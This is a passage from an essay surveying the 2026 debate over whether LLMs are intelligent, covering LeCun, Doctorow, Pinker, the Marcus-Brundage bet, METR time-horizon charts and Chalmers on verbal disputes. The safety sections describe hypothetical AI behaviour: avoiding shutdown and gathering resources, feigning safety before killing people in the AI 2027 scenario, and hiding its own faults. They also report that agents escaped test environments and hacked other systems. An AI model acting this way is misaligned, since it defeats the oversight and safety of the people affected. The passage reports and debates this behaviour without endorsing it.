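LeCun goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor because he objects to the method itself. He grants that LLMs are useful and have a market. But when the investor Annelies Gamble asked him whether they would lead to human-level intelligence, he answered "Absolutely no" (*AI for the Real World*). In a talk that Brown University (2026) wrote up in April, he said that an industry worth hundreds of billions was counting on LLMs to reach that level, and called this "complete BS".

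LeCun argues that LLMs lack a world model, a system that predicts what state the world will be in after a given action. A machine with such a model can plan by predicting where several sequences of actions would lead, then carrying out the one whose result is closest to its goal. LeCun wants to train world models on video, audio and scientific data as well as text. His objection is narrower than Bender and Koller's because he thinks a different machine could succeed. He left Meta in late 2025 to build one, and his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion. He therefore has a financial interest in the answer, although he held this view long before the company existed.

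In talks since 2023, LeCun has also made an argument from probability. If each token has a probability *e* of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at one in a thousand, that is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and one in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens, which would make long tasks almost impossible.

The formula is right, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that errors are irrecoverable. Models now write out pages of reasoning, in which they often backtrack after a mistake, and training rewards attempts that end well even if they began badly. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that models complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day. They could hardly do this if they were unable to recover from mistakes.

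The claim about the physical world has held up better. At a Paris conference in mid-2026, LeCun said that LLMs can pass the bar exam and write code but are "completely useless, essentially" with signals such as industrial video, according to the French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). He said this is why we still have no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves anywhere. "Completely useless" is now too strong. In November, Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot, and the best of them succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. But that success rate, achieved in simulation, is still far too low for a robot to work in a kitchen.

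### Jobs and the bubble

Doctorow is more interested in how companies sell AI than in what it will become. The University of Washington's *Neuroscience, AI, and Society* (2025) reports on his speech there on 4 December 2025. His central claim was that AI can't do workers' jobs, but a salesman may convince their boss that it can, and the boss may then sack them and use AI instead. Bender told KIRO 7 much the same.

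In the speech, Doctorow said that AI companies attract investors by promising that a boss who replaces a worker with AI will keep half the salary and pay the AI company the other half (quoted in Willison, 2025). On this account, investors have put vast sums into AI because they expect a share of the wages that employers save, which depends on the AI either doing the worker's job or seeming to do it.

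Doctorow also borrows a distinction from automation theory. A centaur is a person assisted by a machine, like a driver or someone using autocomplete. Ars Technica's *How to burst the AI bubble* quotes him describing a reverse centaur as "a squishy meat appendage for an uncaring machine". A programmer who spends the day checking generated code is a reverse centaur, and the work is hard because the bugs look so much like correct code. Narayanan considers nearly the same arrangement progress, and compares the worker to a crane operator who directs the machine while it does the lifting. Doctorow and Narayanan differ over who will be in charge, which depends more on employers than on the software.

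Doctorow thinks bosses lay people off because they believe the sales pitch for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at companies that said they had replaced software engineers with AI, and found that every one was under financial pressure and had a reason to prefer that explanation. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, better information about AI would save few of these jobs, because the bosses never believed the pitch.

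In *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage*, Doctorow predicted in January 2026 that investment will run out and most of the models will then disappear, because running the data centres won't be profitable. Marcus reaches a similar conclusion from the companies' costs. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published in November 2026, he cited a report that one family of Claude models had cost $10 billion to develop, and argued that price wars leave little room for profit.

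The AI boom is showing signs of strain. TechCrunch reported in October that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections, and over October and November the main index of American chip stocks lost a quarter of its value. But no leading model has disappeared, and 80,000 Hours reports very rapid revenue growth at Anthropic. Even a crash would not show that the technology is poor, since many investors in Victorian railways lost money although the railways were useful.

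### Intelligence and the wish for power

Pinker's dispute is with the safety researchers. In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined, calling such debates a spectator sport. But in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that Pinker's public writing on the subject had been dishonourable.

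Two months later, Pinker (2026) published a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* It begins with the worst ending of *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligent AI waits until its makers think they have made it safe, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Alexander has estimated the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. The same month as the essay, in the podcast *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* with Shermer (2026), Pinker discussed whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where such precise odds come from.

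In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker answered the question about power by arguing that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. He argued that humans are both clever and domineering because natural selection is competitive, but an engineer can build a clever machine without giving it the wish to dominate.

Safety researchers agree that goals and intelligence are separate, which is why they worry. In the argument Häggström sets out, a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off, even if it had no lust for power. Pinker also wrote in 2018 that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to know that we didn't mean it to. The usual reply is that it might know this and not act on it. So the disagreement is about whether engineers can reliably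 give a machine the goals they intend. Pinker could be right or wrong about that whether or not LLMs turn out to be far more capable than Marcus thinks.

### The ten tasks

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* and agree that success on eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Marcus bet $2,000 that AI would not be able to do eight by the end of 2027, and Brundage bet $20,000 that it would. Both have promised to donate their stakes to charity whoever wins, and the winner chooses where all $22,000 goes.

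Judges acceptable to both men will decide. Ten separate systems would not count, but some tailoring is allowed, up to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. The judges have not ruled yet, so the right-hand column below is only an estimate.

| Task | Likely position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters | Uncertain |
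| Do the same for a new novel | Probably within reach |
| Write newspaper-quality obituaries with no invented facts | Within reach if the system checks its sources; risky from memory |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve puzzles in it | Uncertain |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Within reach if the system looks up every citation |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | The length is no obstacle; "bug-free" may be |
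| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book, fiction and non-fiction | Unlikely |
| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay | Unlikely |
| Make a paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discovery with little human help | Arguable since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| Convert written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably within reach |

On the coding task, the engineer Jarred Sumner described in July how Claude helped translate a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. That project started from working code, whereas the task in the bet must start from a description. For the last task, Marcus and Brundage later specified that a system must succeed on 20 out of 20 papers.

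Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. If the judges reject the book and the screenplay, AI must complete all eight of the others, including the bug-free code. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed an early 83% chance for Marcus, and he is probably still the favourite. But if he wins because no machine has written a great screenplay, in a year when machines are proving famous theorems, few people would take that as proof that LLMs generalise badly.

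### Which limits have held

Sceptics have often done better than enthusiasts on forecasts tied to a date. Around the turn of 2026, Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, including that no system would manage more than four of the ten tasks. He graded these himself, but outsiders also found many misses among the enthusiasts' forecasts. By August, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent AI forecasts and judged four of them wrong, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

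Some of those failed predictions were only early. One of the four was that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Anthropic reported passing that share for its own code in September 2026. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false a forecast that an OpenAI model would probably solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. A different company's model proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, eleven months after the deadline.

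Claims about what the systems cannot do have fared worse than claims about what they do unreliably.

| Claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bigger models bring diminishing returns, so progress is slowing (Marcus, around the turn of 2026) | Overtaken as a claim about progress, which sped up in 2026 |
| Errors pile up until long tasks fail (LeCun, since 2023) | Overtaken for software and mathematics |
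| AI is nowhere close to the great "eureka moments" of science (Narayanan, July 2026) | Hard to maintain for mathematics; open elsewhere |
| LLMs are useless with signals from the physical world (LeCun, mid-2026) | Too strong, but robots remain far behind |
| LLMs guess when they don't know (Marcus) | Holds for some leading models, much less for others |
| Reliability lags behind ability (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Holds |
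| Better models do not quickly raise profits (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Holds |
| Most models will vanish when investment stops (Doctorow, January 2026) | Untested |

Marcus has adjusted his argument. Around the turn of the year, he wrote that many would agree scaling had reached diminishing returns. By November, he acknowledged "an argument that things are improving" and doubted only that they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. He also thinks weak products can do harm. In September, Marcus (2026) called for a public boycott in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* because, he argued, the companies have no serious plan for the risks, though he says he doesn't worry much about extinction.

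Marcus's longer-range forecasts will be harder to check. One, listed in Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, is that "pure LLMs" will still hallucinate and make stupid errors in 2029, while other designs may do better. But the leading products already combine an LLM with search engines, code interpreters and proof checkers. If those combinations become reliable, Marcus can say that he recommended hybrids all along, while Brundage can attribute the success mostly to the LLM.

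## The case that the intelligence is real

Most capability realists don't much mind whether the credit belongs to the LLM or to its tools, because they judge a system by what it achieves. Safety researchers and accelerationists share an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to reach goals in many situations, including unfamiliar ones.
2. The evidence that a system has it is what the system does.
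3. Agents built on LLMs now do a wide range of hard things, some of which nobody had done before.
4. So they have a good deal of intelligence, and newer ones have more.

None of the steps requires consciousness, or understanding in Bender's sense.

The definition in step 1 comes from a 2007 paper by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. They went through dozens of existing definitions and condensed them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also wrote it as a formula:

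Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. V is agent π's expected total reward in μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so an environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about one in a million. A chess program scores almost nothing because it earns rewards only in chess.

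Nobody can calculate this score, because no program can compute K in general. Its weights are also odd, since most of the total comes from environments much simpler than a kitchen. Researchers have mainly used the definition as a guide, looking for success across many different tasks.

### From "Sparks" to "the evidence is clear"

In 2023, Bubeck and colleagues looked for this kind of breadth in an early version of GPT-4. They used a definition of intelligence that covers reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience, taken from a 1994 statement signed by 52 researchers. Critics noticed that the statement also defended claims about racial differences in average IQ, which supports Bender's complaint about where the concept comes from.

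Bubeck's team distrusted standard benchmarks because GPT-4 might have seen the questions in training, so they made up strange tasks of their own. One was the puzzle about stacking nine eggs and a laptop. In another, they asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams. They then deleted the code for the horn and asked the model to put the horn back, and it correctly placed it on the head. They also reported failures, especially on tasks that required planning ahead, and concluded that GPT-4 was an early and incomplete form of AGI.

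This evidence was only suggestive. The team chose which examples to publish, outsiders could not test the same version of the model, and the team's employer, Microsoft, was OpenAI's largest investor.

Bubeck, by then at OpenAI, debated Bender on stage on 25 March 2025. According to the Computer History Museum, Bender argued that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that nobody can check the claim while companies hide the training data. She added that a benchmark is only a selection, with a "whole wide world" outside it. Bubeck partly agreed, saying that benchmarks cannot show understanding and that a person has to judge it by questioning the system and seeing how deep it can go. He ended by saying that LLMs are both parrot and spark, and that the balance is shifting.

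Bubeck thus gave up the easiest argument for his side, rising scores, and relied instead on a judgement about which people will differ. He said understanding is "in the eye of the beholder", which is hard to reconcile with the view that Bender is mistaken.

In a much bolder commentary, published in Nature in February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that AGI has already arrived. Their title ended "The evidence is clear". They define general intelligence as breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within them). They don't require perfection or mastery of everything, because no human has either.

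They also sort the evidence into tiers, as Johnson explains in an article for the authors' university. The lowest is ordinary conversation, where a separate experiment in March 2025 found that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. Above that comes expert work, such as gold-medal performance at mathematical olympiads. The top tier is revolutionary discovery, which the authors did not say LLMs had reached. (The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came nine months later.)

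Much of the commentary answers objections. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, drew a long discussion of whether those answers work.

| Objection | The commentary's answer | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs set no goals of their own | Nor did the Oracle of Delphi, which only answered questions | Whether general intelligence includes forming new goals when circumstances change |
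| They have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech | Hawking had a body, and a childhood spent using it |
| They hallucinate | People have false memories and biases | An expert can often tell which answers are shaky |
| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took one | How an LLM does where data are scarce |
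| They lack a world model | Having one only takes the ability to answer "what if" questions | Whether it can predict the results of its own actions, which is what LeCun means |

One commenter, Daniel Story, found a more serious problem. The commentary uses a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Yet when critics mention tasks that involve moving through the physical world, it calls this an "anthropocentric bias", even though its own definition uses humans as the standard. *Turing cycles*, a blog post from the same week, similarly objects that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The objection is fair, but it weakens the headline more than the argument, because an LLM can have broad and deep abilities, as the commentary says, without matching humans on almost all cognitive tasks.

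### Behaving as if

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) rejects the commentary's starting point. Salvaggio, who studies AI and the humanities at Cambridge, says it assumes functionalism, the view that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. This might have been reasonable in 1950, when Alan Turing proposed judging machines by their conversation and nobody had built one that could pass. But companies have since designed models to pass the test. In Salvaggio's words, an LLM is built "for the explicit task of deceiving functionalists", so using the same tests to build it and to judge it is circular.

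The charge of circularity is strong against the 73% result. Engineers trained GPT-4.5 to imitate human writing and then to please human raters, so its passing for a human mainly shows that the training worked. The charge is weaker when an LLM writes a computer program that runs. Salvaggio accepts this and writes that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell apart from one that codes. The "as if" matters more in other work, where an LLM can write about police brutality as if it had felt a baton in its back, or console a lonely person who then becomes more isolated.

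Realists also reply that Salvaggio is describing behaviourism. Functionalists care about how a system's internal states interact as well as what it outputs. In an objection on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines a giant look-up table that stores a good reply to every possible conversation. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Behaviourists have trouble explaining why, while functionalists can say that the table only looks up entries.

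No one could build the table, because conversations of 1,000 characters, drawn from 30 symbols, would need about 10^1,477 entries, and the observable universe has only around 10^80 atoms. A system that fits in a data centre and copes with new questions must therefore be doing something cleverer than retrieval. Maudlin replies that the table's size doesn't matter. Once we know that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, how small it could be is an open question, and Maudlin thinks LLMs show that it can be small enough to build. But this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is what the two sides dispute.

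Maudlin's better point is that fluent conversation is good evidence of intelligence in a person but weaker evidence in a machine that engineers trained on conversations. Similarly, shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, but they should look harder if they learn that a nearby factory makes convincing fakes. The Nature paper says that we infer intelligence in other people from behaviour and should do the same for machines. Behaviour does count as evidence, but it doesn't follow that the same behaviour counts equally in both cases.

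Safety researchers mostly don't need to settle this debate, because a program that only appears intelligent can still find a real flaw in a bank's software.

### Hours of human work

The evidence realists cite most often is a chart from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has called the chart the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

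The chart shows each model's time horizon, a measure that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains in detail. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It records how long they take when they succeed. Then it runs an AI agent on each task six times, checks for cheating, and fits a curve of this form:

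p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time *t*, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the value of *t* at which the chance is one half.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the task would take a person, and the agent usually finishes several times faster. The agent succeeds about half the time on average across tasks of that length, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. That puts it somewhere between Narayanan's two kinds of agent, one that a company can trust with certain tasks and one that it can't trust with any.

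The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year. METR needed the new tasks because its old ones could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

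Progress of this kind has surprised people who expected a lot of it. In January, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. By March, when one model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecasts for software much too conservative. However, the margin of error on the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's 27 hours comes from different tasks, but it is close enough to 24 that the January forecast may have been about right.

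Two outside analyses help show which parts of the chart are reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same holds for the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans two minutes are nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on the chart. This makes the early progress less impressive, since models were then moving through that range, but it doesn't diminish the recent progress.

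A bigger doubt is whether the trend holds outside tasks that a program can mark. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rates the newest models' test designs "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies have targeted because answers are easy to check.

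The writer Ramez Naam thinks METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared it with internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their employees assign to agents. The comparison used the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Extrapolating the chart gave 26.7 hours for September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the horizons in the companies' data were about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

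OpenAI's agents are much better than "12 minutes" suggests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports, from the company's November figures, that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The two results are consistent if success falls very slowly as tasks get longer. If an agent succeeds 50% of the time on three-hour tasks and 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks, β in METR's formula is only about 0.5. Length would then be a poor guide to which real tasks an agent will fail. The kind of task seems to matter more, since the same agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

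An 80% standard is also strict. No system could meet it if more than one task in five were impossible, and Naam lists impossible tasks among readers' objections. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss. METR itself says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work and need less background knowledge.

### Models that help to build models

Realists also point to how AI companies use their own products. Claude's share of Anthropic's code was over 90%, according to an October securities filing, but this figure doesn't measure how much of that code was worth writing. Anthropic also provides a more relevant figure, estimating that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. This estimate calls for caution because the company based it on ratings by its own models.

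OpenAI similarly says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. The company aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

The best evidence that this work speeds up progress comes from METR, which examined internal data at Anthropic. In early November it estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times faster, which is five months ahead of the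 schedule in *AI 2027*. They all now expect that during 2027 a company will be better off with only AI researchers than with only the world's best human ones, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

The measurement isn't enough to support that forecast. The doubled rate is a rate of improvement on an index that combines many benchmarks, and those benchmarks favor tasks whose results can be checked. The rate could be accurate and still be weak evidence of how well an AI can choose a research direction, which it would have to do well to replace researchers.

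### Danger or abundance

Safety researchers and accelerationists draw opposite conclusions from the same charts. After reading METR's estimate, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that "we are running out of time". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he writes that if AI soon takes over its own development, this is "likely to cause everyone to die, but perhaps it goes well".

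The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". In it, he accuses people who would slow AI of wanting "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death", as quoted in Prospect.

Their shared definition of intelligence, Legg and Hutter's formula, measures only how well an agent collects rewards from its environment, so it cannot settle what a powerful agent would pursue if its designers specified those rewards badly.

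Andreessen answers that it would pursue nothing. In another essay from 2023, "Why AI Will Save the World", he wrote that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it is mathematics and code that people own and control. He accepts that the machine can solve enormous problems but, like Bender and the other critics, denies that it has a mind we need to worry about.

Safety researchers reply that being alive has nothing to do with it. An agent working through a 27-hour task has to set itself many smaller goals, and the resource-gathering in Häggström's argument would be one of them. The Nature article observes that coding agents typically act only when a user starts them. This is true but offers limited comfort, because the agents that escaped their test environments and hacked other systems in the summer of 2026 were also doing tasks that people had set.

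This suggests that "it has no goals" is a poor reason to be confident that such a system won't resist control, because it could resist merely by acting as if it had goals. This doesn't prove that such systems will resist. Accelerationists who judge intelligence by behaviour should also judge goals that way.

The accelerationists' better argument is that engineers will fix these faults as they find them, as they did with aircraft. Safety researchers doubt that this will work for a system that can hide its faults or do irreversible damage the first time it fails. OpenAI partly agrees with both sides, saying that automated research will improve human welfare if done responsibly, but that this does not make rapid self-improvement an outcome to pursue.

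### Two camps or one ideology

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the opposing sides in this quarrel are related. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Prospect, Torres treats the first four as versions of transhumanism, the idea that people can overcome their biological limits. Rationalists try to make better decisions through reason, effective altruists try to do the most good they can, and longtermists give great weight to people who will live in the distant future.

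In their 2024 paper "The TESCREAL bundle", Gebru and Torres trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the hope of a technological utopia drives the race to AGI. On this account, doomers and accelerationists want the same future but disagree about how risky it is to get there. Gebru and Torres want engineers to build systems with a defined purpose, which they can test properly, rather than a machine meant to do everything.

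The history gives them a good deal of support. Yudkowsky co-founded an institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, and only later turned it into one that warns about such AI. Legg and Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, through the institute's annual conference. Andreessen has called himself a "TESCREAList".

James Hughes, a transhumanist sociologist, and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 that the acronym works like a conspiracy theory, lumping together people who disagree and ignoring a long left-wing tradition of optimism about technology. The grouping is certainly loose. Few effective altruists have any interest in cosmism, a Russian movement that hoped to raise the dead, and people who supposedly share an ideology have spent years fighting over whether to pause AI or speed it up.

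The charge is therefore partly right about values. Both groups think the fate of enormous numbers of future people may depend on AI, which helps explain why they care much less than Gebru does about problems such as biased software in welfare offices. But that does not show they are wrong about what the systems can do. The Nature paper uses the examples of Stephen Hawking and the Oracle of Delphi to reach its conclusion, without any argument about future generations, and Chu accepts the models' mathematical ability while protesting against the companies that own them.

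Ideology could still affect what people choose to measure. METR tests whether AI can automate AI research because safety researchers fear that it might. A group worried mainly about how AI affects welfare claimants would have chosen other tasks, and perhaps been less impressed by the results.

### Are the warnings advertising?

Some critics also say that talk of danger helps to sell the product. When a company warns that its software might end the world, it tells investors that the software is extraordinarily powerful. Gebru's remarks about share sales and defence contracts suggest that companies do have an incentive to give such warnings.

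Marketing can't explain where the worry came from. Turing said in 1951 that we should expect thinking machines to take control eventually, when nobody had such a machine to sell. Marketing also doesn't explain why some people were willing to lose money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who works with Lifland, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later let him keep them.

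The charge is more plausible for the companies themselves, though the evidence is mixed. OpenAI reported that its agents fail three-quarters of complex inference coding tasks, which makes its products look less capable. Anthropic made METR remove the most informative evidence from its report on accelerating progress, saying it could help other developers move faster. A company that only wanted to impress investors might have published that evidence in full. But the redactions also left the public with a striking claim and little way to check it, two weeks before Anthropic's shares went on sale. Naam, who doubts the forecasts, and Mowshowitz, who fears they are right, both objected to the redactions.

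## Whether the dispute is about facts or about a word

The deflationary view holds that "are they really intelligent?" has no single answer, because the word covers several properties that usually go together in people, but a machine can have some without the others. Even if Anthropic published everything that METR had to leave out, it wouldn't settle a dispute between two people who mean different things by "intelligent". Someone can hold this view without doubting any of the measurements that METR or Marcus cites.

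### Abilities that come apart

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes several accounts of reasoning that philosophers defend. On the most demanding account, a person reasons only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion, which requires beliefs. If LLMs have no beliefs, they cannot reason in this sense, whatever they can prove. A middle account requires steps that follow a logical rule, regardless of subject, and that operate on sentence-like representations. The most permissive account allows for reasoning in animals, which may sort situations by similarity and act on flexible rules of thumb. The same LLM probably fails the first standard, may meet the second, and has a good chance of meeting the third.

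Which evidence matters also depends on a person's theory of meaning. If speakers need some contact with the things they talk about, a network trained only on text fails however well it does on tests. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name refers through a chain of use leading back to whoever first gave it, so a schoolchild who knows almost nothing about Aristotle can still talk about him. Millière and Buckner report that some philosophers think LLMs can join such chains through the human sentences they train on. Test scores hardly matter on this view either, because reference depends on where the words came from.

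"Understanding" is just as hard to define. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer described it in 2023 as causal knowledge of concepts and how they relate. Mitchell and Krakauer also suggested that there may be distinct modes of understanding, each with its own strengths and limits. Keller and Eisenmann describe a newer framework that separates ability-based accounts, on which a machine understands if it behaves well enough, from model-based accounts, on which it also needs suitable internal representations. A machine can therefore meet the ability-based standard without meeting the model-based one.

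Even a model's behaviour can be mixed evidence of whether it understands something. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses an experiment in which GPT-4o, asked what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, correctly explained that the first and third lines must rhyme. It then completed a verse whose first line ended in "out" with a third line ending in "soft". Asked whether those two words rhyme, it said they don't. A person who can explain a rhyme scheme and spot a bad rhyme can usually also produce a good one, so "she understands rhyme" is a useful summary of all three abilities. GPT-4o showed only the first two in this experiment, so it's more informative to list its abilities separately.

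Keller and Eisenmann object in particular to treating cognition as all or nothing. One of their examples concerns theory of mind, the ability to track what other people believe. In a standard test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker has to say what that person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 could do this. But when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, it often still gave "chocolate" as the answer, even though the person could now see the popcorn. Ullman concluded that such models probably lack theory of mind. Other researchers later found that many of these errors disappeared once the text spelled out what a transparent bag lets people see. Those errors apparently came from a failure to infer what the person could see, rather than a failure to track beliefs.

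Queloz and Beckmann grade understanding more exactly, by its depth and its hold. They call understanding deep if the procedures inside the model are accurate and general, and say it has a firm hold if those procedures reliably control the model's output. A model will perform unevenly if its understanding is shallow but has a firm hold, or if it is deep but has a weak hold. In the first case the model needs to learn more, and in the second it needs to make better use of what it has learned.

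In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated "competence without comprehension" with termites, which build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of one, and computers, which can do perfect arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. The phrase can sound like support for the critics, but Dennett also thought that comprehension comes in degrees and is made out of competences. On that view, a machine doesn't go from merely performing to understanding at any single point, and understanding might be nothing more than a long enough list of competences.

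Treating understanding as a matter of degree still requires saying what would count as having none. If any useful response to one's surroundings counts as understanding, a thermostat has a little of it, and the claim that LLMs have some understanding is almost uninformative. The deflationary view is most useful when its proponents replace a vague question with several precise ones, instead of using "it's a matter of degree" as a reason to stop asking.

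### Banning the word

David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) offers a way to find out how much of a dispute is about words. It begins with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he is never behind it. Once people distinguish these two senses of "go round", they have nothing left to argue about.

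Few words have two such tidy senses, so Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't require definitions:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with its undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence, in the words that remain, that the parties still disagree about and that is part of what they were originally disputing.
3. If there is one, the dispute is at least partly about facts. If there is none, it was verbal, unless the banned word expresses something so basic that no other words can express it.

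If two people agree about Pluto's size, orbit and neighbours, their argument over whether it is a planet may be only about the word "planet". But people who disagree about whether a man is a murderer probably also disagree about the facts, such as whether he used the knife.

For questions like "what is intelligence?", Chalmers suggests replacing the disputed word with numbered versions. Intelligence₁ could be the ability to reach goals in many situations, as in Legg and Hutter's definition, and intelligence₂ could be a grasp of meaning like a person's. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly credits current models with "substantial functional understanding in bounded domains" but denies them the kind that comes with experience. Two people who disagree about whether LLMs understand could both accept that description. The paper also proposes partly replacing the question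 "does it have a mind?" with the question of which tasks the system can reliably perform.

If they did, their dispute would have been verbal. *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) says that the right response to a merely verbal dispute would be to declare it over. The table applies Chalmers's test to the wider argument about LLMs by banning both "intelligent" and "understands".

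| Question without the banned words | Usual answers | Still disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| How does a finished LLM write? | One token at a time, by probability | No |
| Does it learn language as a child does? | No, it trains on far more text and has no childhood | No |
| Do LLMs pass tests that people find hard? | Yes | No |
| Do they sometimes state falsehoods fluently? | Yes | No |
| Will they do well on tasks unlike those in their training? | Critics: seldom. Realists: increasingly | Yes |
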